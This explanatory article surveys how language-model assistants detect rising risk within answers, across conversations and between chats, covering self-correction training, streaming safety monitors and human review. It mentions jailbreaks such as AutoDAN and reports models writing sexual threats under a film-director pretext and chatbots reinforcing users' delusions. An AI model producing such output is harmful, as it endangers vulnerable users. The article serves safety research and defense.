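# Whether language models can be relied on to detect rising risk after an initial safety check

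## What a first safety check sees and what comes after it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. People use them for recipes and computer code, but also to talk about illness, grief and quarrels, so a small share of conversations could end with someone getting hurt. Most assistants therefore run a safety check when a request arrives, before the model starts to answer. But danger can also appear later, whether partway through an answer, over a long exchange, or when the same user returns the next day. Researchers and companies disagree about what will detect it then, partly because of how these models produce text.

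### One token at a time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how this works. The model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Once the software has added "all", the model computes new probabilities, and "the" becomes the most likely next token at 0.77.

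In a chat, the text so far includes the operator's standing instructions, all the earlier turns (a turn is one message from the user or one reply), the newest message, and the prefix, which is the part of the answer already written. The model's own output therefore affects what it writes next, and an early random choice can make a quite different continuation likely. When the request comes in, no finished answer exists yet for a safety check to inspect.

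### Two kinds of initial check

An initial check judges whether a request is safe before the model writes anything, and a separate filter can do this. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, a content filter can block a request before it reaches the Gemini model. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* explains that the developer then receives a reason for the block and no answer. OpenAI's image generator has a similar check, which the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, a safety document, calls "upstream refusals". The card also describes a separate check on the finished image.

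A filter of this sort is usually a classifier, a program that scores how likely a request is to be harmful. The threshold is the score at which the operator acts. A harmful request that scores below it is a miss, and a harmless request that reaches it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a reader needs both rates to judge the filter.

The model's own decision to refuse can also serve as the initial check. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used to train this: a request was either safe, and the model should comply fully, or unsafe, and it should decline. They found the result brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded question and refused a blunter wording that asked for exactly the same information. (Such training can also act mainly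 on the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment.)

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training to judge the safety of the answer rather than the request. A grader scores each finished answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the two scores are multiplied, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. When the model is in use, it still has to apply what it learned to an answer it hasn't finished.

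### What the request leaves open

An initial check can at best estimate P(harm | request), the probability of harm given only the request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines this for a single model as the probability that a judge would call a randomly sampled answer to the request harmful. One could approximate this by sending the model the same request many thousands of times and counting the share of answers judged harmful.

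They did roughly that with 313 openly harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least one harmful answer. An input filter might well have stopped such blatant requests, but the same model could give both safe and harmful answers to the same request.

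Once the model has begun to write, a safety check can estimate P(harm | request, prefix), the probability of harm given the request and the text written so far. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by having the model continue from the same prefix 16 times and calculating the fraction of continuations that a judge model rates unsafe. If four of the 16 are rated unsafe, the estimate is 0.25. The outcome is still uncertain, because the same prefix can lead to a safe or an unsafe response, but the estimate uses evidence that did not exist when the request came in.

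The two quantities are linked by a basic rule of probability. Taking all the prefixes of a given length that the model might write:

P(harm | request) = Σ P(prefix | request) × P(harm | request, prefix)

A risk estimate based only on the request is an average over every way the answer might begin. Suppose a model opens its answer in general terms 99 times in 100, after which the chance of harm is 0.1%, and in technical terms once in 100, after which the chance is 60%. The average is about 0.7%. A filter that estimated this risk exactly would reasonably pass the request. If the model then opens in technical terms, the risk is more than eighty times the filter's estimate. A better filter cannot close this gap, because the model has not started its answer when the filter runs. The operator could refuse every request that carries any risk, but would then turn away many people whose answers would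 have been harmless.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels on requests with the labels on the answers they received. The researchers put about 6,000 requests to seven open models and had another model judge whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious purpose. The request labels, which came from the source datasets, matched the answer labels only 50.46% of the time. This figure looks worse than it is, partly because some source labels mark attempts to slip the model hidden instructions rather than requests for harmful content. Most of the mismatches were also safe answers to requests labeled malicious, so the figure is mainly evidence of false alarms.

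Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. The other 491 drew harmful answers from some models but not others, so no single label on any of these requests could have been right for every model.

Mishra and colleagues also tested classifiers with and without the answer. The best was a version of Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, that they had trained further on their own data. Given the request alone, it caught 85% of the harmful cases, but about thirteen of every fourteen flags were false alarms. Given the full answer as well, it caught 88%, and a quarter of its flags were false. The comparison somewhat favors the test with the answer, because the researchers trained the classifier on requests and answers together and never trained one on requests alone. Four other classifiers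 did better than this one when given only the request, though more than half of their flags were still false.

The better evidence on misses comes from a Microsoft paper, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). Annotators separately rated 1,250 requests and the answers to them on a four-step severity scale. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. Most answers were milder than the request, but 40 (3.2%) were more severe, and 32 of those followed requests rated entirely safe. An operator who reviewed answers only when the request looked harmful would have missed 32 of the 141 harmful answers.

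However, 29 of the 32 were at the lowest grade of harm and none were at the highest. Every answer at the highest grade followed a request that already showed some sign of trouble. The annotators also wrote the requests to cover all the severity levels, so 3.2% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. For single questions, an initial check does miss some harm, but the missed cases seem to be mostly mild. All of these experiments used single questions, while much rising risk (evidence of possible harm that appears or grows after the initial check) builds up over longer interactions.

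### Three places where risk rises

The first place risk can rise after the initial check is within a single answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, whose answer drifts into operational detail after several paragraphs. Hu and colleagues call this kind of drift "unsolicited elaboration".

The onset is the point at which such an answer becomes unsafe. Lenin and colleagues place it at the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer harmful. If an answer opens with a refusal but then gives the procedure anyway, the onset is where the procedure begins. Late onsets may be uncommon. In their first set of training answers, only 2.2% of the unsafe answers had any safe text before the harm, although many of those came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply from the first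 word.

A streaming monitor, a classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it, can make two errors besides the usual false positives and false negatives. It can cut off an answer that would have stayed safe, or it can correctly flag a harmful answer only after the user has read the harmful part.

Risk can also rise during a conversation, where the new evidence comes from the user. Suppose someone asks for help wording a note that offers their dog to a new owner. Most people who ask this are moving house. But if the same person wrote twenty minutes earlier that they could not see a reason to go on, the note may be part of a preparation for suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a request that seems ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

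*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect using three-turn dialogues. Some start innocently and become threatening at the end. In others, the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that sound harmless. Each of these has a matching version with an innocent first turn and closely similar later questions. The model should decline the final question in the harmful version and help with it in the innocent one. A check that reads only the newest message has almost no information to distinguish the two, whatever its threshold.

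Many evaluations have the same limitation because they still score one turn at a time, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out. Long conversations may pose a further problem. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in them. Onset can also be located in a conversation, by turn rather than by character. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, defines it as the earliest assistant turn that a judge cites as unsafe.

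Lastly, risk can rise across separate conversations. A user might write about wanting to hurt a colleague on Monday, close the chat, and open a new one on Thursday to ask about that colleague's working hours. In a single long chat, the earlier warning would still be in the text the model processes, but the new chat doesn't include it unless the operator has carried it over. OpenAI began doing this in 2026 with what it calls safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious concern. Keeping them intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a single answer as it is written does not.

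### From signal to handover

Four things have to happen for an assistant to detect a danger, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

The signal has to be present in text the system can access, so plans that someone never mentions can't be detected. A monitor or the model itself then has to register the signal. A monitor registers it by producing a score above the threshold. The model registers it if its internal activations differ when danger is present, which researchers can test with a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations instead of the text.

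Once a system detects rising risk, its reply has to change. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which what the user and the model say is checked throughout the conversation. According to the card, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. None of these actions by itself alerts another person.

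The final step is handover, when the software passes a case to a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process separate from the model's replies. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, then dismiss the case, act against the account or refer it for closer investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. If parents have linked their account to a teenager's, the company may alert them to signs of acute distress.

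A model can give a user a crisis line number without anyone else learning of the conversation, and a reviewer may not read a worrying exchange until hours after the assistant answered it as though nothing were wrong. A missed escalation is a case in which risk rose and the assistant or its monitors either did not detect it or did not act on it. These two failures need different remedies, because better detection does not help a system that already detects the danger but fails to act.

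### Three views

Some researchers and developers think the model itself can detect rising risk and change its response. It already processes the earlier turns and every token of its own answer, so in their view developers should train it to act on that information.

Others hold that a separate monitor must read the answer as the model writes it, because a model judges a harmful answer poorly while still writing it. The monitor needs its own training and must be able to stop the output.

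Still others hold that software has to hand serious cases to people. Whether someone is in danger often depends on facts outside the chat, and only a person can find those facts, weigh them and go to help.

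## The view that the model can notice and change course itself

The first argument for relying on the model is that it has already read the whole conversation and its own answer so far. An operator could send all of this to a separate monitor, but would then have to run a second model. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, estimate that adding Llama Guard roughly doubles the memory needed by a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A small classifier would need less memory, but it would probably follow a technical procedure or a long family quarrel less well than the model that is discussing it.

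The model can also respond in more ways than a filter, which can only block an answer or let it through. It can leave out a dangerous detail, ask what is going on, or steer the conversation toward help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes both kinds of safeguard in ChatGPT. The company trains the model to reply supportively when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, and classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. A careful reply is presumably better for a person in distress than no reply.

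### Answering less instead of refusing

OpenAI teaches this with a method it calls "safe completion". Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) receives a request with the relevant safety policy and must choose between a full answer, an answer limited to general guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model removes the unsafe results. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone.

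The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favors those with the highest product of safety and helpfulness. If a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, its product is 0.18. Training would favor a general answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, because its product is 0.5. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal can also score well if it points the user to something useful.

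The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with safe completion and one with the older refusal training, and gave both about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to "dual-use" requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and did about as well as the other model on the rest. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on requests about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%.

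The remaining failures also became milder. On a set of 620 requests related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

These results are good evidence that a model can match its answer to the danger it detects, but weaker evidence that it can change course later. In Yuan and colleagues' published example, a question about igniting fireworks, GPT-5 decides in its reasoning to withhold the technical figures before it starts writing the answer. Safe completion in this case works like a more flexible initial check. The reward also depends only on the request and the finished answer, so it doesn't specifically train the model to recover from a bad start.

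### Stopping partway through an answer

A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it, because the words already written make further harmful text more likely. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. If the model produces this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it produce something safer. They reasoned that it may be easier for a model to recognize a harmful answer once some of it exists than to avoid ever starting one.

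In the first of two training steps, the researchers used data that paired each request with a safe and an unsafe answer. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier flagged the fragment, then trained the model to follow that fragment with the reset token and the safe answer. They left the fragment out of the training target because learning to write it would have made harmful openings more likely.

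The next training stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer was preferred to the full unsafe answer. In others, an uninterrupted safe answer was preferred to one that reset halfway and turned unsafe. These pairs discouraged needless resets.

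Nearly all the benefit came from the DPO step. After the first step, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 test requests, nearly all of them harmful; after DPO it reset on 49.9%. It then gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. Repeated tries still defeated the method fairly often: with ten random answers drawn for each request, the Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, compared with 66% without resets.

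Zhang and colleagues also give examples of the model's errors. Asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news, the model declined, reset unnecessarily, and declined again. Such false alarms did little harm, because resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average on the safety tests, and the model almost never reset on ordinary requests. The model made a more serious error when a user who claimed to be a film director asked for a message threatening to ruin an actor's career unless she met his sexual demands. It wrote the threats and never reset.

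Resetting did not guarantee a safe replacement either. The researchers tested the model against several jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around safety training. One of these, AutoDAN, automatically rewrites a long deceptive prompt until it works. Under this attack the Llama model reset in 84.5% of its answers, yet the attack succeeded 37% of the time. Even if all of the 15.5% of answers without a reset were harmful, the model must have reset and still written something harmful in at least 21.5% of its answers.

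The software removes the discarded text when it returns the final answer, so the method protects a user only if the operator holds the text back until then. A user who watches the answer appear word by word would already have read the discarded text.

Phan and colleagues propose progressive self-reflection, a method that needs no further training of the model. The software pauses the model after every 32 tokens and inserts a sentence asking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. It compares the probabilities the model gives to those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model writes a new continuation from there. Otherwise, the software removes the inserted sentence and the model continues its answer.

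On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 77.5% of the time. A single check reduced this rate to 11.1%, and checks throughout the answer reduced it to 5.9%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The method also reduced the rate from 89.4% to 5.5% in the base version of the model, which has had no extensive safety training. Models therefore seem to learn much of the difference between harmful and harmless text from their general training.

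Phan and colleagues also compared self-reflection with separate safety classifiers. NemoGuard, the strongest classifier, left fewer harmful answers than self-reflection on three of six sets of requests, and self-reflection left fewer on two. So a model that checks itself can roughly match a good outside classifier without the extra memory, though the checks take time. They reduced the delay by training a small network to estimate in advance how many checks a request needs.

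Self-reflection can catch only what the model would classify as harmful. When the requests were disguised as language games, checks throughout the answer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers only from 95.8% to 84.8%. The method also relies on software to stop the model, prompt it for a judgment and then rewind the answer, so the model isn't quite noticing the problem by itself.

### Training beyond the opening words

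A third approach responds directly to shallow alignment by trying to make a harmful answer hard to continue at any point, so that no reset or pause is needed. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of a model's training examples.

Kumar and colleagues first had the untrained model answer each request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe example. Requests counted as easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe example. They then ran DPO in three stages from easy to hard, gradually introducing harder examples within each stage. DPO normally limits how far a model can move from a fixed earlier copy of itself, known as the reference. They replaced the reference with the newly trained model after each stage.

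To see how deep the effect went, they took 200 unsafe answers and fed them to the model token by token. At each position they compared the probability of the next unsafe token before and after safety training:

δ(t) = log P_before(token t | request, earlier tokens) − log P_after(token t | request, earlier tokens)

If training has made no difference at a position, δ is zero. A positive value means that the trained model is less likely to continue with that unsafe token. The scale is logarithmic, so small differences in δ mean large differences in probability. Assuming natural logarithms, a δ of 3.3 makes the token about 27 times less likely, which would reduce a probability of 0.5 before training to about 0.02. A δ of 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely, which would reduce the same probability to about 0.00006.

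Kumar and colleagues report averages of 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for their staged version over positions 20 to 100. At these positions, the context already contains at least 19 tokens of a harmful answer, so the measure does test what happens after a bad start.

However, even if one harmful wording becomes less likely, the model may still produce another. Part of the increase may also come from replacing the reference after each stage, which lets the model move further from where it began.

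The rates of harmful answers are more informative. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the staged method gave an average rate of 9.9% across three models, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time instead of 60.0%. The models refused almost no harmless requests. However, these were models of eight or nine billion parameters whose original safety training had been removed. On the normal versions, which already gave few harmful answers, the staged method improved safety only slightly or not at all. It is still unclear how much it would improve the safety of a large commercial model.

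### Earlier turns and earlier chats

All of these methods deal with danger within a single answer. A model that never writes a harmful sentence can still miss that a user is in danger, as in the earlier example of the note about the dog. The update OpenAI announced on May 14, 2026 is aimed at such cases.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier messages in the same conversation. If warning signs have built up, the model should calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or guide the user toward support, even if the latest message looks ordinary. This extends safe completion, since the model can still help with the harmless part of a request. OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training, but the announcement does not describe the training data or the reward.

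The update relies on the safety summaries for danger that spans separate chats. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a summary, how much earlier conversation might matter and for how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries when it replies.

The company tested the update on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported only the improvement in each case. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, each improvement sets an upper limit on the earlier rate. If the rate rose by half, it cannot have started above two-thirds, so the model must have failed at least a third of the time before the update.

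| Test | Reported improvement | Lowest possible failure rate before the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long single conversations, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 33% |
| Long single conversations, harm to others | 16% | 14% |
| Separate conversations, suicide and self-harm (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 28% |
| Separate conversations, harm to others (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 34% |

The last column treats the improvements as relative increases. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier failure rates were higher still.

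The improvements do not show how often the model still fails. A rise in its success rate from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves the model failing in 70% of the test conversations and the second in 10%. The same is true of the 65–80% reduction in inadequate replies that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported for an earlier update.

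The absolute rates missing from the May results would not describe ordinary use anyway, because OpenAI chose difficult cases. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes similar tests as close to a "worst case", usually very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI did report absolute scores for another test, in which 87.8% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies on self-harm were not unsafe, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. That is no improvement, and it means about one reply in eight was unsafe. That test used different conversations, however, so its scores can't replace the missing rates.

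A safe reply may still be unhelpful. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's mental health tests for that model measure only whether it broke the policy, though it matters more whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

OpenAI also had the safety summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, and the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent user as a risk, and the average doesn't show how many summaries contained a serious error. The scores also cover only summaries that were written, so they don't measure how often the system missed an escalation by writing no summary after a user gave a warning sign.

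In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur among people whose earlier messages led to a note.

### When the signal comes from outside

The safety summaries put a note about the danger into the model's context, so the model does not detect the danger alone. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Illinois experiment that tested a simpler version of this. The experiment examined whether chatbots strengthen delusional talk and whether giving the chatbot a score for such talk would help.

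Researchers built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. For each person, a small GPT-5 model imitated the style of five old posts. These simulated users then held 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and with smaller Llama and Qwen models. A separate classifier gave each user message a DelusionScore from 0 to 1, based on how closely it resembled posts from those communities. The scores rose during conversations with all three chatbots. They did not rise for simulated users based on people from forums about cooking, engineering and similar subjects.

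In the second version, the researchers added the DelusionScore of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions at every turn and told the chatbot to respond accordingly, without explaining what that meant. The trend reversed, and with GPT-5, scores that had risen by about 0.021 per turn now fell by about 0.019.

In one example, a user believed that a website's moderators were secretly targeting them. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked whether the user had noticed other signs of being watched. With the score, it said it could not confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works or to help find support.

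The chatbot had the user's message in both versions, and the classifier had less information than the chatbot because it scored only the latest message. So the model could give a more careful reply, but it did not do so from the conversation alone. This supports one half of the case for the model, that it can redirect a conversation where a filter could only stop it, but counts against the other half, that a model with the whole context will act on what the context contains.

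The effect could be smaller in real conversations, because the simulated users were language models, which may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a person with a firmly held delusion would. The same classifier both supplied the signal and measured the result. As a partial check, two people labeled 100 conversations by whether delusional language decreased, and their labels matched the experimental condition 88% of the time.

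The score itself also may not have made the difference. The new instructions introduced the words "delusion score", and that alone might have made the chatbot more cautious. The classifier was imprecise. It gave a remark about someone's "fat paycheck" a score of 0.45, slightly more than the 0.42 it gave a user who described an imagined life as more real than their own. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test a fixed score, a random score or a plain instruction to watch for delusions. If one of those worked equally well, a better standing instruction might replace the outside classifier. Until someone runs that comparison, the experiment is better evidence for a model working with an outside signal than for a model working alone.

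## The view that a separate monitor must read along

The outside classifier in the Illinois experiment only gave the chatbot a score. Supporters of a separate monitor want a second program that can also stop the answer, and they give two reasons for keeping it outside the model.

One argument for a separate monitor is that a model partway through an answer is a poor judge of it, because a prompt that tricks the model into writing something may also trick it into approving what it wrote. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Kelp* that the activations behind each new token serve to predict the next word, not to recognize risk, and that surface wording or a reassuring closing remark can dominate them. However, the direct evidence is mixed, since Phan and colleagues' self-checking models roughly matched a good outside classifier.

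Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, offer some indirect evidence. They compared GPT-5.5, which had instructions but no special training for the task, with a four-billion-parameter monitor they had trained for it. On finished answers, GPT-5.5 had an average F1 score of 86.1 out of 100 and the monitor 88.7. (F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The gap was much wider on unfinished answers. Across five test sets, GPT-5.5 flagged an average of 66% of harmful answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 18% of safe answers at some point. The monitor caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. GPT-5.5 was judging other models' answers, so this doesn't test whether a model can judge its own, but it suggests that judging unfinished text takes training that even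 a very capable model may lack.

The other reason is that an operator can train, test and replace a monitor without changing the model. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, point out that a company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to retrain it, but can still run a monitor with its own rules. The company can also decide what happens after the monitor flags something, such as a refusal, a second attempt or a switch to another model.

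In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried both retraining and monitoring on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, 47.5% of the original model's answers were safe. Retraining it with rewards for safety and helpfulness raised this to 86.5%. Adding a monitor that made the original model rewrite flagged passages raised it to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 83.4% with retraining and 72.0% with the monitor. A monitor can come close to retraining in some conditions, and an operator could use both.

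### When the monitor decides

The simplest monitor checks the finished answer, when all the evidence is available. But if the operator shows the answer as the model writes it, the user may have read all of it before the monitor runs, and if the operator holds it back, the user has to wait. Yu and colleagues' test answers averaged 160 tokens, which would take four seconds to generate at 40 tokens per second, and many real answers are much longer.

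A monitor that scores every token can stop an answer almost at once. But a few words often mean little by themselves. For example, "the quickest way to kill" could come before "a frozen program". The monitor also has 160 chances to raise a false alarm in a 160-token answer. Operators can require several flagged tokens before the monitor stops an answer, but then a little more harmful text gets through.

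SentGuard, a system by Yu and colleagues, checks an answer one sentence at a time. Software holds the tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence is complete, and the monitor then checks the whole answer so far before the user sees the new sentence. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for all 16 checks in an average answer would add 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by letting the model write the next sentence while the monitor checks the current one. At up to 160 tokens per second, a sentence takes longer to write than to check, so only the last check adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, the monitor falls slightly behind and the total delay is 102.5 milliseconds.

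Those figures come from simulated replays and exclude the initial wait, when the user sees nothing until the first sentence is complete. The table includes that wait and is based on a rate of 40 tokens per second.

| Design | Checks in a 160-token answer | Delay | Harmful text the user can see before a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished answer, shown as written | 1 | None | All of it |
| Finished answer, held back | 1 | About 4 seconds before any text appears | None |
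| Every token | 160 | Under a millisecond per token for the fastest monitors | The words up to the flag |
| Every sentence, held until checked | 16 | About 0.3 seconds before the first sentence appears | Any earlier sentence the monitor wrongly passed |

### Teaching a monitor where harm begins

People usually label whole answers as safe or unsafe, so the labels don't show when a monitor should have stopped an answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues therefore built a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label on every token. They first tried comparing each word's probability under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and then asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method produced sensible labels.

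In the end they had a language model label each sentence. In harmful sentences, software then marked the content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and ignored words such as "of" and "the". This method takes little work but is crude, because it also marks harmless nouns in those sentences as harmful.

Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from these labels with the help of a second scorer, which judges the complete answer and which they remove after training. A penalty links the two:

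penalty = −log(1 − a + a × t)

Here a is the probability of harm that the second scorer gives the whole answer, and t is the highest probability that the monitor gives any single token. When a is 0.9, the penalty is about 1.27 if t is 0.2 but only about 0.09 if t is 0.9. The monitor therefore learns to give at least one token a high score when the second scorer rates the whole answer as harmful.

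In use, the monitor stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms are more of a nuisance.

The largest version, with k chosen on separate validation data, caught 97.2% of harmful answers, and 97.1% of its flags were correct. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on finished answers and then applied to answers still being written, caught 98.4%, but almost a third of its flags were false.

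On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after the first 18% of its text. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first tenth and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so a user could read about 75 words of a typical one before the monitor stopped it.

Only 160 of the dataset's 12,837 harmful answers followed a harmless request, the case that an initial check is most likely to miss. The monitor can still respond to a change of direction within an answer. In one example, it responded to the word "However" in an answer that opens by condemning poaching and then offers a step-by-step guide.

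Zhao and colleagues' monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has two small classifiers attached to the same language model. One classifies the request once it is complete, and the other classifies each token of the answer. Both label text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat controversial text as unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find where each unsafe answer in the training data first went wrong. They cut the answer after each token and had several models continue from there. A cut point counted as risky if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. ProbGuard estimates risk in much the same way. For finding the onset, however, continuations can mislead, because some models would produce harmful text from almost any opening. The researchers therefore had another model judge only the text before the cut, with instructions not to guess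 what came next. They marked the first token that failed both tests as the onset and labeled every later token unsafe.

The finished monitor flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. On English answers, the eight-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a sister model that reads the whole answer, so deciding early lowered the score by about three points. In 813 answers for which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, the first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The monitor did worse when answers included the model's written reasoning, which tends to be long and untidy, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

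Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples cut near the first unsafe sentence. On the four test sets built by other researchers, it caught an average of 90.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream. The two models' false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 8.1% and 8.5%.

SentGuard's performance may not be due entirely to its sentence-by-sentence design. On one test set, it caught 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences when Yu and colleagues trained it only on finished answers, and 88.7% when they also trained it on partial answers. They also counted sentences from the start of the answer instead of from the point where it became harmful. A monitor can catch 90% of harmful answers within two sentences only if most of them look harmful almost immediately, so the result is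 little evidence of how well it would detect answers that become harmful later.

### A monitor in front of Claude

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of running a streaming monitor with a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and forbids helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model writes example requests and answers from these rules, and two classifiers are trained on the examples. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

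One classifier checks the request, and a second estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The software stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. The second classifier reads only the answer so far, not the request, so it can misjudge an answer whose meaning depends on the request.

Running the two classifiers required 23.7% more computing. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. The software around a monitor can also fail. During testing, Sharma and colleagues found an error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

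Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This increased the computing required by half. They then reduced it by using two stages. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to some extra computing, so that stage can be very sensitive. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads Claude's activations.

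| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

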